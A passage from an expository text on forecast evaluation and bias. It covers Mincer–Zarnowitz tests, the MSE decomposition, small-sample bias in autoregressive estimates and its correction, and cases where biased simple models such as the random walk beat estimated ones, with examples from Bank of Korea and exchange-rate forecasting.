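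A slope below 1 means that outcomes differ less than the forecasts do, as happens when a forecaster exaggerates. Under-reaction gives a slope above 1. For example, someone whose forecasts move only half as far from the average as they should gets a slope of 2. Vansteenberghe reads a slope below 1 as a sign of under-reaction, which is backwards.

Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, pointed out that an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. By unbiasedness they mean a zero mean error. Since the average outcome is a + b × (average forecast),

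mean error = (1 − b) × (average forecast) − a.

Suppose a regression of outcomes on forecasts has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.5, and the average forecast is 2. The average outcome is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the mean error is zero. But outcomes average 3 after a forecast of 4, and 1 after a forecast of 0. The forecast is unconditionally unbiased but biased given its own value. Evaluators should test the mean error if they only want to know whether the forecasts are right on average, and use the regression if people will act on individual forecasts.

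The joint test can also reject unbiased forecasts far too often when the series wanders, as a random walk does. Webb simulated 1,000 random walks and made 100 forecasts of each, always predicting the last observed value, which is the ideal forecast. The test rejected 189 of the 1,000 at the 5% level, when it should have rejected about 50. In such samples, the estimated slope tends to fall below its true value of 1. A test of the mean error avoids the problem here because the one-step errors are independent noise.

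### Splitting up the mean squared error

Tests show whether a bias is distinguishable from chance. To see how much it contributes to the MSE, evaluators use a decomposition that Mincer and Zarnowitz developed from Theil's work. Replacing Y with a + bF + v gives

F − Y = [(1 − b)F − a] − v.

Least squares makes v average zero and leaves it uncorrelated with F in the sample. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

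MSE = (mean error)² + (1 − b)² Var(F) + Var(v),

with all variances computed by dividing by n. The three terms come from the mean error, the wrong slope and the variation in outcomes that the forecasts leave unexplained.

Take five forecasts and outcomes:

| Forecast | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Error | −2 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +2 |

The mean error is +1 and the MSE is (4 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 4)/5 = 3.8. The regression line is 2 + 0.5F, and the variance of the forecasts is 8. The residuals are 1, −1, 0, −1 and 1, with a variance of 0.8. So

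3.8 = 1² + 0.5² × 8 + 0.8 = 1 + 2 + 0.8.

The mean error accounts for 26% of the MSE, the slope for 53% and unexplained variation for 21%. With hindsight, lowering every forecast by 1 would have cut the MSE to 2.8, and using the fitted line would have cut it to 0.8. Five observations are too few to show that either correction would help next time. Even if the errors were independent, the mean error would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

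Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the decomposition to forecasts by American business economists for 1953 to 1963. In one set, the mean error produced 76% of the MSE for consumer spending, which the forecasters repeatedly underestimated, but under 2% for industrial production. In another set, for gross national product, the mean error accounted for only 5% of the MSE and the slope for 55%. The slope was 0.925, but the forecasts rose so much over the decade that even this small departure from 1 added substantially to the MSE. However, Webb's warning applies here because there are only 11 annual observations and the series trend strongly, so the significance tests on these slopes are not very reliable.

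### Unbiased but uninformative

Suppose monthly sales average 100, with a variance of 100, and follow an autoregression in which 0.9 of any deviation from the average carries over to the next month. Forecasting 100 every month gives a true mean error of zero and an MSE of 100. The ideal forecast, 100 + 0.9 × (last month's sales − 100), has an MSE of 100 × (1 − 0.9²) = 19.

The tests above would not reveal the difference. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression can't estimate a slope from a constant forecast, but it can if the example is changed so that average sales are 90 in summer and 110 in winter, and the forecaster reports the seasonal average. The true intercept is then 0 and the true slope is 1. In the decomposition, all the error counts as unexplained variation, which means only that the forecasts didn't explain it. Most of it was predictable from the previous month's sales.

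Regressing the errors on last month's sales would reveal the fault, but it is easier to compare the MSE with that of a simple alternative, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did. One set of one-quarter-ahead forecasts of gross national product had an MSE 41% as large as that of an autoregression, which is much better evidence of skill than passing a test for bias.

### The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts

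Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, applied these tests to the published forecasts of a central bank with an inflation target. They collected the forecasts by hand from press releases and reports and compared them with actual consumer price inflation in each half-year from 1999 to 2024. They tested each horizon from zero to four quarters separately, using Newey–West standard errors. The Bank published irregularly before 2012, so the samples range from 25 to 45 forecasts.

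The mean errors below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the forecasts were unbiased.

| Quarters ahead | Forecasts | Mean error | p-value | Intercept | Slope | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | +0.08 (0.04) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 36 | +0.20 (0.12) | 0.10 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
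| 2 | 42 | +0.23 (0.21) | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 25 | +0.30 (0.47) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 26 | −0.13 (0.42) | 0.76 | 1.56 | 0.42 | <0.01 |

No mean error is significant at the 5% level, but at four quarters the joint test still rejects its null hypothesis. This is an example of Holden and Peel's case in real data. At the average forecast of 2.46%, the fitted line gives 1.56 + 0.42 × 2.46 = 2.59%, which is very close to the forecast, but at a forecast of 3.5% it gives only 3.0%.

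Seong and Lee suspected that opposite biases were cancelling out. They divided the forecasts according to whether inflation was above the target when the Bank made them, and tested whether the mean error was zero in both groups. They rejected this hypothesis for forecasts one quarter ahead and three quarters ahead (p < 0.01 for both), but not for those zero, two or four quarters ahead. At the two horizons where they rejected it, the forecasts tended to be too high when inflation was at or below the target and too low when it was above, so they erred towards the target. Seong and Lee note that other researchers have found a similar pattern in the European Central Bank's forecasts. When Seong and Lee ran the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with separate lines for the two groups, they rejected the joint null hypothesis at every horizon except zero.

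These rejections are weaker evidence than they appear. Some groups contain as few as 10 forecasts. For the 13 forecasts made one quarter ahead with inflation above target, the test statistic is 162, against a critical value of 5.99. Such a large value from so few observations suggests that the estimated standard errors are much too small. Inflation was also below target for most of 2013 to 2016 and above it in 2021 and 2022, and the errors kept the same sign for long stretches, so the record contains only a handful of separate episodes. The results at different horizons don't independently confirm each other either, because their errors tend to move together.

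The way Seong and Lee divide the forecasts may also create some of the pattern. They classify a forecast published in February by actual inflation over the whole first quarter, which the Bank could not yet know. If prices rise less than expected, the forecast turns out too high, and the same surprise makes the quarter more likely to count as below target. Even an ideal forecast would then seem to lean towards the target. This can matter only when inflation is close to the target, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Using the previous quarter's inflation would have avoided the problem.

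The insignificant mean errors also do not show that the Bank's forecasts are unbiased. At three quarters ahead the standard error is 0.47, so a bias would have to be about 2.80 × 0.47 = 1.3 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detection, which is very large for a bank with a target of 2 or 3%. The data can rule out a bias that would matter to most users only for the current half-year, where the standard error is 0.04.

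Although Seong and Lee emphasise inflation, the plain mean error test shows more bias in the Bank's forecasts of economic growth. On average, these were 0.50 percentage points too high three quarters ahead (24 forecasts, p < 0.01) and 0.33 points too high four quarters ahead (25 forecasts, p = 0.04). Later revisions to the growth figures may account for part of this, because Seong and Lee mostly used final figures. They found little sign of bias in the unemployment forecasts.

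They also tested whether the bias in the inflation forecasts was stable enough to correct for, by subtracting the relevant group's past mean error from each new forecast. From 2016 to 2019, this correction reduced the root mean squared error by 1 to 22% at three of the four horizons tested. From 2020 to mid-2024, it increased the error by 27 to 38% at all four.

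## What estimation does to bias in autoregressions

Forecasters can also look for bias at one of its sources, the estimated parameters of the model. The simplest useful case is the first-order autoregression, which forecasts a series from its last value alone:

yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

Here ε is a shock with mean zero, and ρ is the persistence, which lies between −1 and 1 if the series is stationary. The long-run mean is m = c/(1 − ρ). If m = 100 and ρ = 0.9, sales of 120 in one month are followed by average sales of 118 in the next, because 0.9 of the deviation from the mean carries over.

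Forecasters usually estimate c and ρ by least squares, regressing each value on the one before it. In short samples, the estimate of ρ is too low on average, but the forecasts can still be exactly unbiased.

### Why the estimated persistence is too low

Fitting an intercept has the same effect on the slope as first subtracting the sample mean from every value. Kim and Durmaz (2010), in *Bias Correction and Out-of-Sample Forecast Accuracy*, trace the bias in the slope to this subtraction. A positive shock in March raises sales in March and the following months, so it also raises the sample mean. February's sales then look low relative to that mean. Positive shocks therefore tend to follow values that look low, and negative shocks tend to follow values that look high. As a result, the estimated slope tends to imply a faster return to the mean than the true slope does.

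Some bias remains even if the forecaster knows the mean. When the shocks in a sample happen to push the series away from its mean, the estimated slope is too high, but the series also spreads out more. This reduces the overestimate, because the spread is in the denominator of the slope. When the shocks happen to push the series back toward its mean, the estimated slope is too low, and the smaller spread makes the underestimate larger.

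Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias*, sets out the classical approximations, which date from 1954. With T observations and a known mean, the bias in the estimate of ρ is about −2ρ/T. Estimating the mean adds −(1 + ρ)/T, for a total of

−(1 + 3ρ)/T.

Van Giersbergen shows that estimating a linear trend as well as the mean adds another −(1 + ρ)/T to the bias. For ρ = 0.9 and T = 50, the bias is about −0.04 with a known mean, −0.07 with an estimated mean and −0.11 with an estimated mean and trend.

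A bias of −0.07 makes deviations seem to fade much faster than they do. Half of a deviation disappears in 6.6 months when ρ = 0.9, but in 3.6 months at the average estimate of 0.826. When Kim and Durmaz fitted autoregressions to an index of commodity prices, least squares gave a half-life of 3.4 years, while two methods of correcting the bias gave 5.5 and 6.8 years.

The approximation gets worse as ρ approaches 1. For ρ = 0.95 and T = 100 it gives a bias of −0.039, while Kim and Durmaz found −0.043 in simulations. Individual estimates can miss the true value by much more. In a random walk of 100 observations, where the true slope is 1, the estimate falls below about 0.86 one time in twenty.

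### Unbiased forecasts from biased coefficients

When the slope is too low, the intercept compensates. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2003) shows that the bias of the intercept is −m times the bias of the slope, where m is the mean of the series. With m = 100, the true line is 10 + 0.9y, and the average fitted line is about 17.4 + 0.826y. Both lines give 100 when y = 100. The fitted line is too low when y is above 100 and too high when y is below 100, so the errors could cancel out over many forecasts.

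Fuller and Hasza proved in 1980 that they cancel exactly, however short the sample. Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*, give the conditions for this when the shocks are normal. The first observation must have the same expected value as the rest, and the expected forecast must exist, which it does up to T − 3 steps ahead. Pesaran and Timmermann note that the shocks need not be normal, as long as their distribution is symmetric and the forecast has a finite expected size.

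The proof uses symmetry. If every shock changes sign, including the one that sets the first value, then every deviation from m changes sign too. The estimated slope stays the same, because least squares calculates it from products of two deviations, and reversing both signs leaves a product unchanged. The deviations of the forecast and the next outcome from m therefore both change sign, and so does the forecast error.

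Suppose a series has a long-run mean of 10 and the observations are 14, 11, 8 and 8. Least squares gives a slope of 0.5 and a forecast of 7.5. If the next value is 9, the error is −1.5. The mirror image of this history around the mean is 6, 9, 12 and 12, which gives the same slope and a forecast of 12.5. The next value is then 11, and the error is +1.5. If the shocks are symmetric, the two histories are equally likely. Every possible error therefore has an equally likely opposite, so the expected error, if it exists, is zero.

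This argument holds even if the fitted model is wrong, as long as the data are symmetric around their mean and the estimated slopes stay the same in the mirror image. The forecasts therefore stay unbiased with the wrong number of lags, as Dufour proved in *Unbiasedness of Predictions from Estimated Autoregressions When the True Order Is Unknown* (1984). In Dufour's extension to several series, each equation can have different lags and can even leave out relevant variables. In every case the whole distribution of the errors is symmetric about zero, so their median is also zero.

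The argument fails when shocks are skewed, because a series and its mirror image are then not equally likely. For example, a shop's sales may occasionally jump but never fall as sharply. Taking logarithms may make the shocks symmetric, but converting an unbiased forecast of log sales back to sales generally introduces a bias. The argument also fails when the long-run mean changes, but Pesaran and Timmermann prove that it still holds when the slopes or the shock variance change.

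### Why unbiased forecasts can still be inaccurate

Forecasts that are unbiased by the symmetry argument can still have large errors. Suppose each quarter's deviation from the mean is 0.8 times the deviation four quarters earlier, plus noise. Adjacent quarters are then uncorrelated, so a first-order autoregression will usually estimate a slope near zero and forecast close to the mean. Even in a long sample, its MSE is 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8 times the noise variance, although its forecasts are unbiased if the noise is symmetric.

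Estimation error makes forecasts less accurate even when the model is correct. Magnus and Pesaran calculated the exact MSE of forecasts with zero bias for a stationary series with ρ = 0.9 and a noise variance of 1. One step ahead, the MSE is 1.37 with 10 observations and 1.17 with 20, compared with 1 if the forecaster knows the parameters. Four steps ahead with 20 observations, it is 4.12 instead of 3.00.

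The contrast is greater at longer horizons. With normal shocks, the MSE is finite only up to (T − 3)/2 steps ahead, so a four-step forecast from ten observations has an infinite MSE even though it is exactly unbiased. This forecast depends on the fourth power of the estimated slope, and in rare samples that slope is far above 1. The resulting errors are enormous, but they are as likely to be positive as negative.

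### What changes once the last value is known

The theorem is about the average over all occasions, but a forecaster always knows the last value of the series. Pesaran and Timmermann give the expected error after a particular last value as

(last value − m) × (bias of the estimated slope).

In the sales example with T = 50, the forecast bias after sales of 120 is 20 × (−0.074) = −1.5. Sales will average 118, but the forecast averages 116.5. After sales of 80, the forecast is 1.5 too high on average. The forecasts return to the mean too fast in both cases, and the two biases cancel in the overall average.

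This formula uses the average slope over all samples, so it is wrong when forecasters continue the series they fitted, as they usually do. A series that ends far above its mean has typically had a run of positive shocks, and these also affect the estimates. For normal shocks and a long sample, the slope is then off by about [ρ(z² − 3) − (1 + ρ)]/T, where z is the distance of the last value from m in standard deviations of the series. The same shocks also raise the whole fitted line by (1 + ρ)/T times the last value's distance from m. Adding the two effects gives

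expected error ≈ (last value − m) × ρ(z² − 3)/T.

So the forecast returns to the mean too fast only if the last value is within about 1.7 standard deviations of it. Beyond that, it returns too slowly. If the standard deviation of sales is 20, the expected error is about −0.7 after sales of 120 and +0.7 after sales of 140. These figures are rough, because 50 observations is a short sample for such a persistent series.

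### Correcting the coefficient

Since the approximate bias is known, a forecaster can correct for it. The correction named after Maurice Kendall replaces the estimate r with r + (1 + 3r)/T. With T = 50, it changes 0.826 to 0.896, close to the true 0.9. But the corrected estimate has a standard deviation 1 + 3/50 = 1.06 times that of r, which raises the variance by 12%.

In large samples, this correction removes a squared bias of about (1 + 3ρ)²/T² and adds a variance of about 6(1 − ρ²)/T². The corrected coefficient therefore has a lower MSE when ρ is above about 0.41. Both terms are proportional to 1/T², so this threshold does not depend on the sample size.

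Correcting the estimated slope doesn't guarantee a better forecast. A higher slope changes the forecast most when the last value is far from the mean, and in those cases the forecast may already be returning to the mean too slowly. With symmetric shocks, the forecasts had no unconditional bias to remove, so the correction can be justified only if it makes the errors smaller.

Kim and Durmaz tested this with two corrections, using 5,000 simulated series for each combination of persistence and sample size. Recursive mean adjustment subtracts from each value only the mean of earlier observations, so later shocks can't affect that mean. The grid bootstrap simulates series with many candidate values of ρ and chooses the value at which the median estimate equals the observed one. The table gives the change in root MSE relative to least squares with 50 observations, where a negative number means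 the correction reduced the error.

| ρ | Recursive mean, 1 step | Grid bootstrap, 1 step | Recursive mean, 6 steps | Grid bootstrap, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| 0.80 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +1.6% | +3.4% |
| 0.90 | −1.0% | −0.4% | +1.7% | +4.0% |
| 0.95 | −3.4% | −3.0% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| 0.99 | −14.4% | −13.1% | −12.3% | −17.2% |

The largest gains can't be reductions in the whole forecast error. Magnus and Pesaran's exact one-step MSE for ρ = 0.99 is 1.16 times the noise variance with 20 observations, and it falls as the sample grows. Even a forecaster who knew the true parameters could therefore reduce the root MSE by at most 7%. Kim and Durmaz probably left the unpredictable shock out of their error measure. If so, a 14% reduction in their measure is less than a 2% reduction in the ordinary root MSE. The signs in the table still show where correction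 helps.

For ρ = 0.99, the one-step gain from recursive mean adjustment falls from 14% with 50 observations to 6% with 100 and 1% with 200, although Kim and Durmaz conclude that sample size matters little because the bias and the variance both fall as the sample grows. The gain seems to depend on how close ρ is to 1 for a given sample size. Adding a second lag can make correction riskier. With 50 observations, a persistence of 0.9 and a second lag, the grid bootstrap increased the six-step error by 10 to 11%.

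Kim and Durmaz also forecast seven quarterly commodity price indices, starting with 69 observations and adding one each quarter. Recursive mean adjustment reduced the root MSE of the main index by 3% one quarter ahead and 6% two quarters ahead. For textiles, the least persistent index, it increased the error by 1% one quarter ahead and 4% six quarters ahead. They take this as support for correcting only very persistent series. But the estimated persistence of textiles was 0.92, hardly below the 0.93 of two other indices. When they used a moving window of 69 observations instead, correction improved the one-quarter textile forecasts by 2%. Six of the indices are components of the seventh, so the seven results are not independent.

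In *Forecasting autoregressive time series with bias-corrected parameter estimators* (2003), Jae Kim compared four corrections in models with a linear trend, where the bias of the slope is larger. All four could improve accuracy substantially when ρ was at or near 1, especially in small samples. A bootstrap correction for the mean bias did well over the widest range of parameters. It simulates many series from the fitted model, re-estimates the coefficients on each, and adds the average shortfall back to the original estimates.

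### Least squares, median-unbiased and random walk forecasts

Another correction, due to Donald Andrews, chooses the value of ρ for which the median of the least squares estimator equals the observed estimate. Medel and Pincheira (2015), in *The Out-of-sample Performance of an Exact Median-Unbiased Estimator*, compared it with least squares and the random walk forecast, using 10,000 simulations and estimation windows of 50, 100 and 200 observations. The random walk forecast is also unconditionally unbiased for any stationary series, even with skewed shocks, because the last observed value and the future value have the same mean.

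The ratios below are the root MSE of the median-unbiased forecast divided by that of each alternative, with 50 observations and normal shocks. A ratio under 1 means the median-unbiased forecast had the smaller root MSE.

| ρ | Least squares, 1 step | Least squares, 12 steps | Random walk, 1 step | Random walk, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
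| 0.975 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.22 |

Correcting the bias made almost no difference one step ahead but reduced the forecast error by 4 to 14% twelve steps ahead. With 200 observations, it changed the error by at most 1% at either horizon.

These results probably overstate the benefit of the correction. Medel and Pincheira describe searching for the corrected coefficient only among values between 0.01 and 0.20 below the true one. A real forecaster doesn't know the true value and can't restrict the search this way. The restriction also rules out coefficients above 1, which cause the worst least squares errors at long horizons. It may explain why their corrected coefficient had a lower variance than the least squares one, although Kim and Durmaz found that correction usually raises the variance. The random walk's wins at high persistence are more convincing,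 because it won even though the restriction favored the corrected forecasts.

Medel and Pincheira also report ratios close to zero at the longest horizons. With 50 observations, the MSE of least squares is infinite from 24 steps ahead, so the simulated averages at those horizons depend on a few explosive forecasts. The ratios are therefore weak evidence that correction removes almost all the error in a typical forecast.

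### When the correction is worth making

The choice of estimator usually matters little for a forecast one step ahead. Ledolter (2009), in *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions*, used simulations to test Kendall's correction and one by Maurice Quenouille. Quenouille's correction doubles the full-sample estimate and subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves of the sample. The bias of the coefficient had little effect on the accuracy of point forecasts, but it made least squares prediction intervals too narrow at horizons of more than one step.

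The formula for the variance of a four-step forecast error shows why. With known parameters and a noise variance of 1, it is

1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + ρ⁶,

which is 3.00 for ρ = 0.9 but only 2.47 for ρ = 0.826. A forecaster who uses the lower value will make the interval 9% too narrow. A nominal 95% interval would then contain about 92% of outcomes, even before allowing for the other effects of estimation error. Someone who needs a range as well as a point forecast therefore has a stronger reason to correct the coefficient.

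Bias correction tends to lower the MSE of point forecasts when ρ is very close to 1 and the sample is short, but it tends to raise the MSE several steps ahead when ρ is about 0.8 or 0.9. Short samples make these cases hard to tell apart. With 50 observations, the least squares estimate averages about 0.87 if ρ is 0.95 and about 0.83 if ρ is 0.9, and individual estimates often miss these averages by more than the gap between them. An estimate of 0.85 is compatible with both values, yet in Kim and Durmaz's simulations the grid bootstrap slightly improved six-step forecasts when ρ was 0.95 and made them worse when it was 0.9. Some forecasters avoid the problem by setting ρ to 1 instead of estimating it.

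## Choosing a simpler model despite its bias

Setting ρ to 1 when its true value is 0.98 introduces a small, permanent error into the model but avoids the error of estimating ρ. Forecasters face the same choice when they decide whether to include a predictor, a seasonal pattern or an extra lag. A model that leaves one of these out is usually biased given the information it ignores, but it can still have the lower MSE if the data are too few or too noisy to estimate the omitted effect well.

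### A rule for one coefficient

Suppose a shop's weekly sales differ from their usual level by

y = βx + ε,

where x is the number of adverts above or below the usual number, β is the extra sales per advert and ε is noise with variance σ². The shop plans its adverts in advance, so it knows x when it forecasts. Least squares gives an estimate b, which is unbiased for fixed parameters and has variance v. Using b adds (b − β)x to the forecast error, and the square of this averages vx². A forecaster who fixes the coefficient at some value k instead adds (k − β)x, whose square is (k − β)²x². Fixing the coefficient therefore lowers the MSE when

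(k − β)² < v.

Leaving adverts out of the model means setting k = 0. This makes forecasts more accurate on average when β² < v, that is, when the true effect is smaller in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate.

Which model is better depends on the sample size because v shrinks as data accumulate, while the mistake in k stays the same. Say each advert sells 2 extra units, the weekly number of adverts has a standard deviation of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. With T weeks of data, v is about 40²/(4²T) = 100/T. Ignoring adverts adds 2² × 4² = 64 to the MSE. Estimating their effect adds about 1,600/T, which is 160 with 10 weeks of data, 64 with 25 and 16 with 100. The shop should therefore ignore adverts until it has 25 weeks of data and include them after that. The difference is fairly small because the noise adds 1,600 to the MSE of both models. With 10 weeks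 of data, the simpler model has an MSE of 1,664 and the fuller one 1,760.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, work out the rule for a regression that keeps an intercept and one other predictor. If both predictors have variance 1 and a correlation of r, the squared coefficient divided by the variance of its estimate is

ψ² = Tβ²(1 − r²)/σ².

The one-step MSE is σ²(1 + 3/T) with the doubtful predictor and σ²(1 + ψ²/T)(1 + 2/T) without it. The smaller model has the lower MSE when ψ² is below T/(T + 2), which is just under 1. When the two predictors are highly correlated, leaving one out is more likely to help, because the other captures most of its effect. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) gives a version for several predictors, due to Wu, Harris and McAuley. Dropping q predictors helps if qσ² exceeds the squared effects that the remaining predictors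 can't reproduce, summed over the sample.

### Applying the rule when the coefficient is unknown

Because β is unknown, the decision in practice rests on the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. Its square averages about ψ² + 1, so the tie at ψ² = 1 corresponds to a squared t-statistic of 2, or a t-statistic of 1.41, which is significant at the 16% level. Akaike's information criterion, a common formula for choosing models, has the same cut-off for one extra coefficient. The usual 5% test requires a t-statistic of 1.96 and excludes many predictors that would have improved the forecast.

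With 50 observations, the formula that Castle and colleagues use implies that, compared with always keeping a predictor, testing it at the 5% level lowers the MSE by 1.8% if it is irrelevant and raises the MSE by up to 3% if it is moderately useful. At the 16% level, the gain and the maximum loss are both about 1.6%. But the formula treats the size of the estimated coefficient as unrelated to whether it passes the test. An irrelevant predictor passes only when chance has inflated its estimated coefficient, so keeping it then adds more error than usual. With normal errors, allowing for this reduces the best-case gain at the 16% level to 0.8% and the worst-case loss to 1.2%. The possible gain and loss from testing a single predictor are therefore similar, and someone with good reason to think the predictor matters can keep it without testing.

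Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) found that the rule's threshold of 1 still applies when a predictor's average level shifts suddenly, either just before the forecast or during the forecast period. If the forecaster also has to predict the predictor and doesn't foresee the shift, the resulting error far outweighs any difference between the two models.

### Exchange rates that return slowly to their average

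A real exchange rate is an exchange rate adjusted for the difference in price levels between countries. Many economists think it tends to return to a long-run average, as the theory of purchasing power parity implies, but only slowly. By one well-known estimate, half of any deviation disappears in three to five years.

Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek (2012), in *Real exchange rate forecasting*, assume that the logarithm of the rate follows a first-order autoregression with mean m, persistence ρ and shock variance σ². The ideal forecast h months ahead is m + ρʰ(y − m), where y is the latest value. The random walk forecast is y itself, which differs from the ideal by (1 − ρʰ)(y − m). Since the variance of y is σ²/(1 − ρ²), the random walk adds an average of

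σ²(1 − ρʰ)²/(1 − ρ²)

to the MSE. An autoregression estimated from R months of data has the right form but adds approximately

(σ²/R){h²ρ²ʰ⁻² + [(1 − ρʰ)/(1 − ρ)]²}.

The first term in the braces comes from estimating the persistence and the second from estimating the constant.

If deviations halve in five years, ρ = 0.9885. With 180 months of data, the random walk adds 0.006σ² to the expected squared error one month ahead, and the estimated model adds 0.011σ². Twelve months ahead, they add 0.73σ² and 1.33σ². The random walk is therefore more accurate at both horizons, even though it is the wrong model. Its advantage is proportionally smaller when the unavoidable noise is included. At twelve months this noise is 10.6σ², which brings the total to 11.3σ² for the random walk and 11.9σ² for the estimated model.

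One month ahead, the two formulas reduce to (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) and 2/R, and they are equal when

ρ = (R − 2)/(R + 2).

For 180 months this is 0.978, a half-life of 31 months. If deviations take longer than that to halve, the random walk is more accurate. The half-life at which the two models are equally accurate rises to about 35 months for forecasts a year ahead and 45 months for forecasts five years ahead. It also rises with the length of the sample. For forecasts one month ahead, it is 21 months with ten years of data and 42 months with twenty, and if the true half-life were five years, a forecaster would need about 29 years of data before the estimated model became more accurate than the random walk. Turner (2004), in *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)*, derives such thresholds for different horizons and uses them to choose between the two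 models.

The formula for the estimated model is a large-sample approximation and probably understates that model's error. For ρ = 0.99 and 20 observations, it gives an added error of 0.10σ² one step ahead, while Magnus and Pesaran's exact figure is 0.16σ². Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek, however, checked their results for 180 months by simulation.

The random walk forecast is unconditionally unbiased here, as it is for any stationary series. Lunsford and West (2023) give a short proof in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*. The successive one-step errors are y₁ − y₂, y₂ − y₃ and so on, so all but the first and last values cancel when the errors are summed. The forecast is biased only conditional on the last observation. For example, if deviations from the average halve every five years, the random walk forecast for a year ahead is about 2.6% too high for a currency 20%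 above its average and about 2.6% too low for one 20% below.

### Imposing a half-life instead of estimating it

The random walk fixes ρ at 1, but a forecaster can fix it at a more plausible value. Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek impose a half-life of five years and estimate only the average. The table shows how much error each method adds twelve months ahead, in units of σ², calculated from their formulas for 180 months of data.

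| True half-life | Random walk | Estimated | Five years imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.29 | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| 2 years | 1.53 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| 3 years | 1.13 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| 5 years | 0.73 | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 years | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.52 |

The imposed value doesn't have to be very accurate, since it beats both alternatives when the true half-life is between two and about eight years. Even when it is exactly right, an error of 0.41 remains, because fifteen years of such a slow-moving series give only a rough estimate of its average.

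To test this on real data, Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek forecast the real exchange rates of nine major currencies against their trading partners. They re-estimated the models each month on the previous 15 years of data and made forecasts from 1990 to 2012. They took the imposed half-life from research on pre-1990 data, so it was not tuned to the test period. The table shows each model's MSE divided by the random walk's, averaged over the nine currencies.

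| Months ahead | Five years imposed | Half-life estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 24 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Imposing the half-life reduced the MSE by 9% two years ahead and by 23% five years ahead. The model with the imposed half-life was more accurate than the random walk for seven currencies and less accurate for the Australian and Canadian dollars. The estimated model was less accurate than the random walk up to two years ahead but more accurate at five years.

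These gains are larger than the 5% at two years and 11% at five years that the formulas imply for a true half-life of five years. A half-life of three years would imply 11% and 20%, so reversion may have been somewhat faster than the imposed rate. The gains may also be partly due to chance, because the test period contains only four separate five-year stretches and the nine exchange rates are not independent, since one currency can't rise without others falling.

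Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2015), in *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP*, repeated the test with windows of 10 and 20 years. Twelve months ahead, the estimated model's average MSE relative to the random walk fell from 1.21 with 10 years of data to 1.09 with 15 and 0.98 with 20, as the rule predicts. These averages exclude Australia because the published tables give the same figures for its 10- and 20-year windows, apparently by mistake. With 10 years of data, some estimates for the British pound were far off, and the MSE three years ahead was 13 times that of the random walk.

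Imposing a half-life of three, five or ten years gave similar results a year ahead, but imposing a half-life of one year raised the average MSE to 30% above that of the random walk. A loose prior centred on five years, which lets the estimate depend mostly on the data, gave nearly the same forecasts as plain estimation.

The method worked less well for 18 other currencies. By the paper's count, the imposed half-life beat the random walk for nine, roughly tied for six and lost for three. For Portugal, Greece and Taiwan, its MSE five years ahead was 1.7 to 3.2 times that of the random walk. Most likely, these countries' real exchange rates were drifting to new levels. A forecast that pulls them back to the old average would then be wrong in the same direction year after year. Unlike estimation error, this bias doesn't shrink with more data.

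Nominal exchange rates, the ones quoted in markets, are notoriously hard to forecast better than a random walk. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues forecast them for the nine major currencies by assuming that the return to the average happens entirely through the nominal rate, not through prices. The average MSE was 6% below the random walk's two years ahead and 16% below it five years ahead. The same seven currencies improved. There was no gain one month ahead, and the five-year forecasts for Australia were 21% worse.

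### When the correct model loses

In the exchange rate tests, nobody knows the true process. Kolassa (2016), in *Simplicity in forecasting*, avoided this problem by simulating 10,000 monthly series from a known process. Each series has a level of 140 plus a seasonal effect that rises from 0 in January to 16 in June and July and falls back to 0 in December. The noise has a standard deviation of 30. Each model uses 12 months of data to forecast the next 12.

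The correct model is given the shape of the seasonal pattern and estimates two numbers, the level and the strength of the pattern. The simple model estimates only the level, so it forecasts the same amount every month. The correct model fitted the first 12 months better, but in the next 12 its MSE was not lower than the simple model's in any calendar month, and it was clearly higher in January, June, July and December.

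This follows from the rule for one coefficient. The true strength of the seasonal pattern is 1. The squared deviations of the seasonal effects from their average add up to 359 over a year, so the estimated strength has a variance of 900/359 = 2.5. Since 1² is less than 2.5, leaving the pattern out lowers the MSE. The expected MSE over the year is 1,005 for the simple model and 1,050 for the correct one. The gap is widest in the months when the seasonal effect is furthest from its average, because an error in the estimated strength changes the forecast most in those months.

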